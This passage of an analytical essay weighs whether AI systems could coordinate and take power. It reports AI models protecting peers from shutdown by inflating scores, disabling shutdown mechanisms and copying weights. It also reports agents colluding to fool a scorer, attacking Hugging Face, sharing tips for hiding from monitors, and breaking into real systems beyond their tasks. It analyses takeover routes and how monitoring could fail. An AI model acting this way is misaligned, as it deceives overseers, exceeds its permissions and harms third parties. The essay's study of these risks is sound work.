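The same facts count against what the Knight First Amendment Institute essay said about AI's abilities. In April 2025 it said AI's effect on real software engineering seemed modest, and called unreliability a major barrier to useful AI agents. A year later, Google announced that a team of agents had built an operating system for $916.92. Kapoor, Narayanan and three colleagues criticised the announcement sharply because Google's "single prompt" ran to thousands of lines and the company had not released the code. But they agreed it added to mounting evidence that agents can work for very long periods with little or no help.

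Barak and Edelman expected AI to overtake people at software engineering and hacking "over the next few decades", but much of that has happened in four years. They also wrote that reinforcement learning, or training by reward, had had very limited success outside games and other simple settings. They saw a basic obstacle to using it for long tasks. If each step has a 5% chance of leading to a dead end, only about 0.6% of 100-step attempts succeed, so the system rarely gets a reward to learn from. Developers have since used the method widely for mathematics and code, starting from models that already succeed some of the time. This progress doesn't refute the claim about strategy, because Barak and Edelman count any task as short-term if it produces a result that someone can judge on its own merits, such as a working program. Nobody has yet had time to test an AI's ten-year plan.

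In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not do meaningfully better than trained people, particularly in teams, at forecasting political events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They thought this because skilled humans are already close to the limit of what is possible in both.

If people are already near the limit of how well anyone can forecast, AI should catch up with them and then stop improving. This prediction would be wrong if AI went on to beat good teams of forecasters by a clear margin. The question is still open. The forecasting platform Metaculus runs tournaments that compare AI systems with professional forecasters, and the professionals won the early ones. But the systems they beat were weaker than today's, so those wins don't show that AI will stop at the human level.

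The persuasion prediction is harder to check. Barak and Edelman also doubted that intelligence helps much with manipulation, since even a clever adult struggles to talk a child out of a toy. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that tests of AI persuasion often require people to give up very little. In the study they discuss, some tests only measured whether people believed a claim, and others measured whether they would give a £20 bonus to charity, which many people would do willingly. A conclusive test would require trying to talk people into doing themselves real harm, which no ethics board would allow. The prediction may also be too narrow, because an AI could gain a great deal of power by convincing people that helping it was good for them, as Agent-5 does in *AI 2027*. The prediction matters to the sceptics' wider argument because Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that AI would be easier to control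 if fears of superhuman persuasion were unfounded.

The case that humans would stay in charge now depends mostly on institutions. AI can outperform people at many tasks without being in charge, as long as people control what it can access and can take that access away.

### Where the four positions part

The four positions disagree on five main points:

1. **Whether separate AI systems would act as one side.** The argument from numbers requires huge numbers of copies to work together against people, while sceptics expect many AI systems to stay on the side of the people they work for.
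2. **How far skill at a computer can be turned into power in the world.** Those who fear superintelligence think that a clever enough system could get whatever it needed from the physical world, and sceptics think that experiments, factories and human permission would hold it back.
3. **Whether people could stop a takeover once it began.** Believers in a deliberate takeover think that AI systems would hide, spread or strike before people could respond, while sceptics think that people would notice in time and still control the chips, the electricity and the weapons.
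4. **Whether human work would lose its economic value.** Gradual disempowerment requires AI to replace people in almost every role, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to move into new work, much of it overseeing AI.
5. **Whether ownership and votes would keep people in control.** Kulveit and colleagues think that legal rights would mean little once institutions no longer needed people, and sceptics think that owners and voters would keep the final say even if AI did most of the work.

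## Whether separate AI systems would act as one side

A takeover by expert-level AI would need a great many systems to work together. The balance-of-power objection is that rival AI systems of similar strength might instead keep each other in check, as rival states have done, and some might help people against the others.

On Cold Takes, Karnofsky calls this a reasonable objection to many horror stories about AI. He thinks it fails if AI systems have different goals from humans and are willing to coordinate against us, because the outcome would then depend on how their total number and resources compare with ours. He compares such systems to people on the eve of a revolution, who mostly don't attack their government until they see a chance to band together and win.

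That is a good answer if the AI systems all join in, but whether they would is the point in dispute. Some simple algebra shows how much depends on it. Suppose AI systems have total strength A, humans have strength H, and a share s of the AI systems joins a plot. (Real strength isn't a single number, but the comparison is still useful.) If the remaining AI systems fight for the humans, the plotters are the stronger side only when

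sA > H + (1 − s)A, which means s > ½ + H/2A

If the remaining systems stay out of it, the plotters need only s > H/A, where s is the share of AI systems in the plot, H is the strength of humans and A is the combined strength of all AI systems. So if AI systems are four times as strong as humans, a plot needs more than 62.5% of them if the rest help humans, but only more than 25% if the rest stay out. A balance of power therefore requires AI systems to help people stop a plot, not merely decline to join it.

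### Copies and crowds

Human conspiracies often fail because the conspirators differ. One gets frightened, another takes a bribe, and a third has a brother on the other side. Copies of one AI model have the same training and weights, and therefore the same dispositions. If one copy would join a plot, another copy in the same situation probably would too. Copies still behave differently at times because they work on different tasks, read different things and choose their words partly at random, but their choices vary much less than those of different people.

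It is harder to say how far this extends to models from different developers. Suppose five developers each have a system that would join a plot with probability 0.3. If the five choices are independent, the chance that all of them join is 0.3⁵, or 0.24%. If they are fully correlated, so that whatever moves one moves them all, it is 30%. For cases in between, let c be the chance that some common cause makes all five choose alike:

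chance that all five join = 0.3c + 0.3⁵(1 − c)

Even if c is only 0.1, the result is about 3%, or 13 times the independent figure.

A plot might not need all five, however. If the systems are equally strong, and together four times as strong as humans, the algebra above gives these chances of a plot strong enough to win:

| What the systems that don't join do | Systems needed | Chance if choices are independent | Chance if choices are fully correlated |
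|---|---|---|---|
| Help the humans | Four of five | 3% | 30% |
| Stay out of it | Two of five | 47% | 30% |

If the systems that don't join a takeover stay neutral, independence makes things worse, because when five systems decide separately, at least two are quite likely to join. Variety among AI systems therefore protects people only if the loyal systems act against the takeover.

### Do models favour one another?

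Models from different developers learn from much of the same text, which leads them to make similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. The overlap was substantial, and it was larger for more accurate models. This doesn't show that the models share goals, but it is a reason to doubt that systems from different developers would make independent choices.

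*Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, a 2026 conference paper, tested whether AI models would protect each other from shutdown, which is closer to taking sides. The researchers gave eight models from six developers tasks that put another model at risk of shutdown. They told each model about its past dealings with the other one, but never asked it to protect its peer. For example, Fortune (2026) reported that a model might have to grade a peer's work, knowing that a low score would get the peer shut down. All eight models protected peers at least some of the time, in ways that included inflating scores, disabling shutdown mechanisms and copying a peer's weights to another server. Some graded honestly only when they thought people were watching. The models protected peers more often when those peers had been cooperative, at rates of up to 99%.

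The 99% figure is the highest rate, not a typical one. The motive is also unclear. In another article, Fortune (2026) quoted the researchers' suggestions, which include patterns learned from human data, a general aversion to harming other agents and "something resembling AI solidarity". Only solidarity would make the models natural allies against people, since a system averse to harming any agent should also be averse to harming humans. Whatever the motive, the result is a problem for plans to have AI systems police each other, because a system in that role would have to grade its peers honestly.

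AI systems might also cooperate because they expect to think alike. In a prisoner's dilemma, each of two players gains by betraying the other, but both end up worse off if both betray. Say that mutual cooperation pays 3 each and mutual betrayal pays 1 each, while a player who betrays a cooperator gets 5 and leaves the other with 0. If a player believes that the other will make the same choice with probability q, cooperating is worth 3q on average and betraying is worth q + 5(1 − q). Cooperation is then better whenever q is above 5/7, or about 71%. Two copies of one model could easily pass that threshold without exchanging a word. (Some philosophers reject this reasoning, since one player's choice doesn't cause the other's, but what matters here is whether models act on it.)

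*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) gave models a score for how similar the other player in a game was to them, and found that a high score could induce cooperation. Models varied drastically in how they responded. When they judged similarity for themselves, they tended to rate another model's reasoning as highly similar to their own, so models from rival developers might cooperate because they overestimate how alike they are. However, developers often want their agents to cooperate in such games, and being willing to split a payoff is very different from being willing to overthrow anyone.

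The best evidence that AI systems would not act as one side comes from an experiment on whether they report each other's cheating. *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (2026) put agents in teams with a peer that cheated and checked whether their final reports mentioned it. Anthropic's Claude models mentioned the cheating in 87–97% of reports, and the other models in 0–20%. The developer mattered far more than the threat of being caught, since telling agents to expect an auditor made little difference (31% overall against 29%). Mentioning a cheat in a routine report is a much smaller step than exposing a plot, but the differences are very large for systems that learned from similar text.

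Claude models were also among those that protected their peers from shutdown. This is compatible with reporting a peer's misconduct, since plenty of people would report a colleague for fraud but refuse to help execute one. But it means that one experiment can't be used to predict which side a model would take in another. On the present evidence, models from different developers share some tendency to protect each other but differ greatly in whether they report each other, so their behavior is well short of fully correlated.

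### The Hugging Face attack

A large real case involving copies of the same model occurred in July 2026, when OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on a test of hacking skill and meant to keep them apart. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, and some 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI gave three outside investigators access, two of them from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) attributes about 95% of the agents to one unreleased research model and 5% to GPT-5.6 Sol.

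Of 533 agents already using the shared message board when the attack began, more than 90% quickly joined in. Many recognised that the attack was outside their task, and some had ethical doubts, but this rarely changed what they did. The investigators found one agent that refused to take part and between three and six that considered alerting a human, but none that tried to. If each of the 1,200 agents had independently had a 1% chance of raising the alarm, the chance that none of them would have done so was about 1 in 170,000. Either the agents were far less likely than that to report each other, or their choices were strongly correlated, or both.

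Cotra, whose earlier work was the source of Karnofsky's estimate of how many copies could run, was one of the investigators. She had expected to find a few agents that had broken out separately, and was surprised, among other things, by how much the agents gave up for each other. Agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own task so that the group could learn something, often after pressure from other agents. They also didn't free-ride on one another's work, although free-riding is a standard reason to expect large conspiracies to fall apart.

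However, the 90% figure covers only agents that had been on the board for at least four hours, most of which were already cheating together, not the tens of thousands that OpenAI launched. The agents also had a common problem, since many had tasks that turned out to be impossible and they wanted to fool the same automated scorer. When the investigators had an AI system classify the motives of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time, 97 showed an interest in the scorer and 21 in helping their peers or the group. OpenAI had also trained agents to collaborate in some settings, which may explain part of their readiness to take orders from strangers.

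The agents also did not act as a single unit. They overwrote each other's work, one impersonated another by accident, and one gave its peers only about 40 seconds to veto a risky step. When an agent asked whether it should email a real person under false pretences, another vetoed the idea on ethical grounds, and the first obeyed. By the end of the period the investigators studied, the agents had not found a general way to fool the scorer.

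The agents also influenced each other. One gave "task impossible, peers doing it" as its justification for continuing. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* warns that misbehaviour a model picks up from what it reads during a task, rather than from training, might be dangerously correlated across copies. If so, a harmless model could join a plot after reading the plotters' messages, and testing one copy on its own would not reveal this.

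This seems to have happened more than once. Fortune (2026) reported that AI agents had made more than 15,000 edits to a German wiki to swap tips on cheating, hacking and hiding from human monitors. About half the accounts had names that referred to OpenAI. When moderators began deleting the pages, one agent posted a workaround for the others. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, argued in his newsletter Import AI (2026) that more capable agents will increasingly create their own ways to communicate, and that this could make it easier for them to develop goals that nobody gave them. The same issue describes a swarm of mathematics agents at Google DeepMind that began cheating and counter-cheating, so agents that share a developer don't always act as one side.

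### About ten minds

How many separate choices there would be depends on how many developers there are. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez, who interviewed him in September 2025 for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, that AI might come to run almost everything while only one to five companies each ran a million copies of their one to three smartest models. Then "basically 10 minds" would decide almost everything. (Multiplying out his ranges gives anything from one to 15.)

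The market already has few leading developers. A video by 80,000 Hours about *AI 2027* names Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind as the most notable, with China's DeepSeek as a surprise contender, and explains that training a leading model takes about 10% of the world's most advanced chips. Bengio and colleagues report that 12 companies published or updated plans in 2025 for managing the risks of more capable models. That count is probably too high for Kokotajlo's purpose, because a company can publish a plan without having one of the strongest models.

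Even if developers' systems choose independently, they are more likely to all join a plot when there are fewer of them. If each joins with probability 0.3, the chance that all of them join is about 0.0006% with ten systems, 0.24% with five and 9% with two. Treating a million copies of a model as one mind, though, assumes that they would all choose alike, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face didn't quite do so. Having few models also helps overseers, because a government could examine ten models very closely, while nobody could check the loyalty of a million different employees in depth.

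### Rivals and informers

Sceptics can accept all this and still doubt that rival systems would combine. An AI that wanted power for its own ends would have little reason to help a competitor's AI with different goals take over. To work together, the two would have to find each other, agree how to divide the gains, and trust each other to keep the deal after humans could no longer enforce it. Either could instead report the plot to humans for a reward, since humans would still hold most of the money and computer chips.

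AI systems with different goals could still form an alliance. The United States and the Soviet Union fought Germany together in the Second World War and became enemies soon after. In *AI 2027*, the American and Chinese systems make a secret deal although their makers are rivals. AI systems may also find some of the practical problems of cooperating easier than people do. For example, after the accidental impersonation, the agents on OpenAI's message board started signing important messages cryptographically, though at least one agent trusted a signature without checking it.

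People can give AI agents more reason to betray a plot. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) borrows from how governments break up price-fixing cartels. It suggests paying agents from a bounty pool when they flag suspicious behaviour by others, and running separate agents that only look for collusion. Even if these measures miss some cases, a fair chance of exposure may be enough to deter a plot. If one in every hundred agents is a reliable informer, a plot that recruits 100 agents at random has a 37% chance of including no informers, and one that recruits 500 has less than a 1% chance.

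That calculation assumes that the informers would report the plot. If they are copies of the same model as the plotters, they may sympathise with them or be persuaded by the same arguments. METR's investigators faced this problem because they had far too much material to read and relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, to analyse it. They noticed no lies, but found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing, and they couldn't rule out that it had misled them. Informers from a different developer would be safer, and the experiment on cheating peers suggests that some models would be much better informers than others.

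The balance-of-power objection is therefore weak against a plot among copies of one model, and much stronger against a plot that needs several developers' systems. It would be stronger still if companies and governments deliberately used rival models to watch each other. It gets weaker if one developer pulls far ahead, because copies of its model might then be strong enough to win without allies.

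### What would settle it

Researchers could test this by putting leading models from five developers on a shared channel, giving them a reason to conspire against their users, and providing an easy way to alert a human. They would need to record which models joined in the same trial, not just how often each one joined. If each model joined 30% of the time, 50 trials would be enough to distinguish fully correlated choices from independent ones, because all five would join in about 15 trials if their choices were fully correlated and probably in none if they were independent. Researchers should also count how often the models that stayed out reported the others, which is just as important.

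A reassuring test result would be hard to trust on its own, because Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. An unplanned incident in which agents from rival companies found each other would be better evidence, especially if some of them had a clear way to alert people. The Hugging Face attack can't provide that evidence, since all the agents that investigators identified came from OpenAI.

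## How far skill at a computer can be turned into power in the world

Even if thousands of AI systems took the same side, they would still be programs running on somebody's computers. Perhaps the most common objection to the idea of a takeover is that AI has no body, so it can't carry a rifle, occupy a television station or repair the power line that feeds its own datacenter.

Powerful people do little physical work themselves. A president or a chief executive spends the day reading, talking and signing documents, nearly all of which could be done over the internet. The people who carry out their orders have reasons to obey, such as the law, a salary or habit. An AI with no legal authority would need another way to get physical work done. It could break into existing machines, pay people, persuade or deceive them, threaten them with weapons, or build robots to replace them. Researchers have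 learned a good deal about how well AI can hack and persuade, and much less about whether it could make a fortune or run a factory.

### Breaking into computers

To gain power by hacking, AI systems would have to break into well-defended organisations such as banks, power companies, armies and AI companies, then stay in control while those organisations tried to remove them.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, builds simulated company networks, called cyber ranges, to test whether AI models can break into them. In April 2026, AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a range called The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts. By December, two OpenAI models had completed a much harder range, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

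Zero Energy is the network of a fictional company that does sensitive research. AISI spent five months building it with the security firm SpecterOps, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK's cyber defence agency, reviewed the design. Unlike earlier ranges, it had no weak path deliberately built in for the models to find. The models started with a connection to the network but no login details, and their only instruction was to gain administrator control of the research systems.

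*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs on the test range and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and its fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. We can be 95% confident that its true success rate on this range is above 78%, because a less reliable model would have less than a 5% chance of succeeding 12 times in a row.

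Several conditions made the test easier than a real attack, most of them listed in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026). AISI had switched off the safeguards that block hacking requests in public use. The computers ran automated protection, but no security team, human or AI, was there to respond to an intruder. One of Windows' stronger defences was off because it clashed with the simulation software, and the systems lacked the latest security updates. A mistake in the network's setup gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. The network was also small and had no cloud services or real users.

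Some of these differences could make a real attack easier. A real company has old, forgotten software and staff who click on malicious links, which gives an intruder more chances. The missing security team matters most for a takeover, because people would be trying to stop a serious attempt, and 15 hours is long enough for a good team to notice an intrusion. Money would not be an obstacle, since a million dollars would pay for about 6,000 attempts at $168 each.

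AISI's results support OpenAI's view that both models have reached its "Critical" level for hacking. A model qualifies if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only the goal. However, *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, still found a limit in tests on real products. GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of the hard challenges, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved any in the top category, "elite".

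AI models have also broken into real organisations without anyone meaning them to. Anthropic searched about 481 million records of its models' work and described four such incidents in a September 2026 assessment. The models were doing security exercises and had been told they had no internet access, but a setup mistake had left them connected. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious code to a public software library. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used information leaked from one of them to enter a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.

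The four incidents involved seven runs, and in each a single copy did all the work, over 10 to 34 hours. None of the models recruited other copies, hid what it had done or pursued anything beyond the exercise. Anthropic now thinks the models were reckless and too ready to explain away evidence that their targets were real. The incidents are strong evidence that AI can get into ordinary organisations' systems, but not of what it could do with a wider goal. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that models from Google, OpenAI and Meta also reached real systems during tests that summer, mostly by basic means.

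Criminals and governments are also using AI to attack, and defenders are mostly coping. The NCSC has seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). But the attackers exploited no new kinds of weakness, their tools were easy to detect, and good standard practice would have prevented nearly all of the attacks. Many of these attackers rely on cheap open models, which lag behind the best, and the NCSC warns that future tools may be harder to detect.

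Breaking into a computer network also falls far short of controlling the organization that owns it. In 2021, criminals broke into the network of Colonial Pipeline, a company that carries much of the fuel for the US East Coast. The company shut its pipeline and paid a ransom of about $4.4 million, but fuel was flowing again within a week, and the US government recovered most of the bitcoin. The attack caused shortages in several states, but the attackers never decided where the fuel went. To rule by hacking, AI systems would have to stop the owners of thousands of such networks from unplugging, wiping and restoring them.

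An AI company is a far more useful target for an AI than a pipeline it can only switch off. AI systems run on the company's servers, so an AI that controlled them could run more copies of itself. Christiano's scenario starts at an AI company, and Zero Energy is the closest public test of that first step, but it doesn't show how a model would fare against a company that knew the attacker was its own AI.

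### Earning money

In Karnofsky's argument, AI copies pay for their own growth, so they must be able to earn more than they cost to run. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy cost about $11 an hour, or $96,000 a year for a copy that runs nonstop. A copy that did a good programmer's work around the clock would easily earn that much. A million copies would cost $96 billion a year, roughly a tenth of US military spending.

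It would be harder to find customers and get paid. A freelancer usually has to prove who they are to a bank, to a tax office and to the website that finds them work. In the incident with the malicious code, Mythos 5 needed a phone number to register an email address. It tried some payment credentials and looked for cryptocurrency to buy the number with, and both attempts failed. One of the most capable models in the world couldn't raise the price of a phone number. It then found a free way round the problem, so it turned out not to need the money. (It was trying to solve a security exercise, and might have done better if its task had been to get rich.)

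Direct tests of AI in business go out of date quickly. In 2025, Anthropic let Claude run a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month. Claude sold things below cost, gave discounts to people who talked it into them, and lost money. Later that year, Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety published the *Remote Labor Index*, which tested AI agents on 240 projects that human freelancers had already done for pay. The best agent produced acceptable work on 2.5% of them. Today's models are much better, so these results are a starting point and a poor guide to what AI could earn now.

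AI systems already bring in a lot of money, but it goes to the companies that own them, as one would expect from Grace's argument. To finance a takeover, AI systems would have to divert some of that money or secretly earn their own.

Even a large fortune can be a fragile form of power, because banks and governments can take it away. In 2022, Western governments froze roughly $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves, even though Russia had an army and nuclear weapons. AI systems with neither would have to keep their fortune small enough to escape notice, or persuade people to own it for them on paper.

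### Persuading and recruiting people

AI is now better than the best human persuaders at changing people's minds in a text conversation. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, with four experiments involving 6,923 people. For the main comparison, people rated their agreement with a UK policy from 0 to 100, chatted about it with an AI or a human for a median of 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. These debaters chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

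| Persuader | Average change in agreement, compared with an unrelated chat |
|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching on the AI that beat them | 9.7 points |
| AI | 13.9 points |

The AI's advantage came from the amount it could write. It averaged 294 words a reply and answered almost at once, whereas the debaters wrote 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write short messages at a human pace, it did as well as the coached debaters. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 at human speed. Whether the claims were true made little difference to how well they worked.

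This is one of the few tests in which researchers have taken away an AI's advantages to see what is left. The AI was about as persuasive as a champion debater, and won by saying more. That fits the argument from numbers and speed better than the argument from superior intelligence, which would lead us to expect an AI to win with fewer words. But the models weren't superintelligent, and a more intelligent one might win that way.

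The advantage extends to small sums of money. In another of the experiments, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. The AI increased the average donation by 21 pence, while the canvassers increased it by 7. But nobody could lose more than £1, so the experiment doesn't test Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about persuading people to act against their own interests.

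The effects also faded. Among people Hackenburg and colleagues contacted again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had almost disappeared. After about four and a half months, the researchers detected no effect on a new decision about donating.

The people in these studies had all agreed to discuss the topic. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested persuasion during ordinary chatbot use instead. They built a general-purpose chatbot and had 3,160 people use it for four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, some of them used a version that secretly argued against their view of universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. This moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question,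 a difference too small to distinguish from zero, while a single conversation in which the chatbot argued openly moved it by 21 points.

Part of the reason is that basic income never came up in conversation for 40% of the people in the secret group. But the secret arguments also worked much less well on the people they reached. On the researchers' more sensitive scale, the average effect across the whole secret group was 0.034 standard deviations. If all of it came from the 60% who were exposed, the effect on them was about 0.06 (0.034 ÷ 0.6), a sixth of the effect of the open conversation (0.36).

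These experiments measure average opinions, which would matter for winning a referendum. A conspiracy would need particular people to do specific tasks, such as renting a building or ignoring an alarm, but it might not need many people. If 500 million people talked to an AI and one in 100,000 was willing to help it, it would have 5,000 helpers. Cortés and Pizarro also relied on the minority of people who had their own reasons to join them.

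However, anyone the AI approaches can report it. If each person it asks helps with probability *p* and reports it with probability *r*, then

average number of recruits before the first report = *p* ÷ *r*

If 1% of the people a rogue AI asked for help would agree and 10% would call the police, it would recruit an average of 0.1 people before someone reported it. Open recruitment is a poor strategy unless the AI knows whom to ask. Hiding the work's purpose would be much more effective, because very few people report an employer who pays on time and asks for something ordinary. MIRI's argument about paying people for physical work relies on this. No published experiment has measured how often people would do such work for an AI, or how far the AI could go before they became suspicious. This seems to me the largest gap in the evidence on persuasion.

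### Biology and weapons

AI systems might use weapons to threaten people or to kill those who could resist. Biological weapons get the most attention because a disease can spread by itself, so its maker would need no army. An AI would have to design the weapon, which is largely computer work, and someone or something would then have to make and test it in a laboratory.

AI is improving quickly at design. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* describes using general-purpose models for work that specialised biology models usually do. In one experiment, GPT-6.2 designed small proteins to attach to five target proteins, a common early step in developing a medicine. For each target, some of the designs worked. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), gives the success rate as 35 out of 322, or 10.9%. The original paper on RFdiffusion, a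 specialised model, reported 19%.

A low success rate matters less when a laboratory can test many designs. If each design has a 10.9% chance of success and the results are independent, testing 20 gives about a 90% chance of at least one success. But GPT-6.2 relied on specialised models to fill in the proteins' sequences and choose which designs to test, and on a protein company to do the laboratory work. Attaching to a target is also far simpler than anything a weapon would have to do.

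The laboratory work seems to be harder to learn from a computer. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 beginners in a real laboratory. Half could use AI models and the internet, and the rest had only the internet. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed a core set of laboratory tasks, compared with five (6.6%) in the other group.

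With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks, their best estimate was that AI made success 1.4 times as likely, with a range that included no benefit. The trial also used models from mid-2025. An AI that needed laboratory work for a takeover would try to hire professionals rather than rely on beginners, so the trial is better evidence that hands-on skill is a real barrier than that the barrier would stop an AI with money.

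Even a terrible weapon doesn't give its owner control. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, yet the Soviet Union tightened its hold on eastern Europe in those years. A threat works only if people believe it and the side making it can survive the response. AI systems that depend on people for electricity and repairs would be threatening their own suppliers. This is why the AI systems in *AI 2027* wait until robots can run the economy before they kill anyone.

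Conventional weapons raise a different problem, because governments may put AI in charge of them. To take power, an AI that already flies an army's drones would need to disobey orders at the same time as enough other systems, but it wouldn't need to design or steal weapons. How likely this is depends mostly on how much control armies give to AI and how they keep it in check, and the public evidence on both is poor.

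### Robots and factories

AI systems could manage without people only if machines did all the work that keeps computers running. Chips wear out, and replacing them requires chip factories, mines, chemical plants, power stations and transport. A single company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and each machine has around 100,000 parts.

Robots are still far less capable than AI systems that work at a computer. The International Federation of Robotics counted about 4.7 million industrial robots in the world's factories in 2024, 9% more than a year earlier. Most repeat a few movements in a place that engineers have arranged around them. Robots that can cope with unfamiliar places are newer and much less reliable. When the company 1X began taking orders for a $20,000 household robot in October 2025, it planned to have human operators guide it remotely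 through chores it hadn't learned. Software improves faster than robots partly because a program can practise millions of times in a day, while a robot handling real objects practises more slowly and has to wait for someone to clean up after its mistakes.

The number of robots today matters less than how fast it could grow. Suppose AI systems needed 500 million general-purpose robots, or about one for every seven workers in the world. At 9% growth a year, the present number would take more than 50 years to reach that. But factory output can grow much faster in an emergency. American factories built fewer than 6,000 aircraft in 1939 and about 96,000 in 1944, so output doubled roughly every 15 months. If the stock of robots grew at that rate, it would reach 500 million in a little over eight years.

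The wartime factories had the support of the government, the public and millions of workers. AI systems would need similar support, at least until robots could build robots. Without it, robotics is the slowest route to power. In *AI 2027*, an arms race provides this support. That is more believable than AI systems building a robot economy in secret, since nobody could hide hundreds of millions of robots or the mines that supplied them.

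But AI systems would need robots only if they wanted to do without people. A government doesn't need to replace its citizens with machines to rule them, and the people who now run the power stations might keep running them for AI systems, especially if they were still paid and didn't know that anything had changed. The lack of a body is therefore a strong argument against a sudden takeover that leaves AI systems independent of us, but a weaker one against a takeover that relies on human workers.

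### How hard would extinction be?

The RAND Corporation, an American research institute that often advises the US government on defence, has studied these physical obstacles in the most extreme case, where AI kills every human being. *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by Michael Vermeer, Emily Lathrop and Alvin Moon, examines whether AI could do this through nuclear war, engineered diseases, or deliberate changes to the climate.

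They couldn't rule extinction out, but they concluded that it would be immensely hard to bring about, because people are numerous, adaptable and spread across the whole planet. The world has about 12,000 nuclear warheads, which would probably leave survivors even if someone fired them all. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would still leave about 800,000 alive. To make the Earth too hot to live on, someone would have to produce enormous quantities of powerful greenhouse gases, which would take a large industry and a long time. Slow methods would give people a chance to notice and respond, so extinction would be very unlikely to happen by accident. An AI would need four things:

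- the aim of causing extinction
- access to the physical systems that could do it, such as weapons or chemical plants
- the ability to keep running without human maintenance
- the ability to persuade or deceive people into helping, and to avoid detection

Some of these obstacles would remain however intelligent the AI was. A superintelligence would have the same 12,000 warheads unless it could get more built. But it might use methods nobody has thought of, as Yudkowsky and Soares warn, so RAND's study is more informative about AI near human level than about superintelligence.

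Taking control would require much less than causing extinction. An AI seeking control wouldn't need to aim to kill everyone, and it could rely on people for maintenance as long as they kept providing it. It would still need access to physical systems or to the people who operate them, and it would have to persuade, deceive or hide. A disaster far short of extinction could also end organised resistance. If only 800,000 people survived, scattered around the world, they would be unable to retake a datacenter, though by then the AI systems would have to keep it running themselves.

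Controlling people is harder than causing their extinction in one respect, because AI systems that ruled living people would have to stop billions of them from taking power back, year after year. Dictators manage this with police, informers and soldiers, most of whom have to be willing to follow orders. RAND's reasons for doubting extinction don't carry over to takeover, but its study also had no need to consider this difficulty.

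### How wide the gaps are

An AI could combine these routes, using hacking to get money and the money to hire people for what it can't do itself. An AI that started with nothing would have to build up these resources while hiding from everyone who might object, and so far no AI is known to have got beyond the hacking. An AI that already ran a company's accounts, hiring and purchasing would start with money and with staff used to following its instructions. The gaps below apply to AI systems that start without that kind of position, and they shrink as people put AI in charge of more things.

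| Route | What a takeover would need | Best evidence | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer intrusion | Entry to well-defended networks, and lasting control against owners who fight back | GPT-6.2 Astra beat AISI's hardest range in 12 of 12 runs, with no defenders responding | Small for getting in, large for staying in control |
| Money | Enough income to pay for large numbers of copies, and a way to hold it that nobody can freeze | Mythos 5 failed to buy a phone number in one of the incidents Anthropic described; tests of AI in business are from 2025 | Uncertain, and probably moderate; getting paid seems harder than doing the work |
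| Persuasion and allies | People who will do particular jobs, knowingly or not, without reporting it | AI beat champion debaters in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues; secret persuasion hardly worked in the one by Velez and colleagues | Small for changing opinions in a conversation, unknown for recruiting accomplices |
| Biology and weapons | A weapon that works, someone to make it, and a way to survive the consequences | OpenAI's models designed proteins that worked in a laboratory; beginners gained little measurable help in the trial by Hong and colleagues | Large for AI working alone, smaller with expert help |
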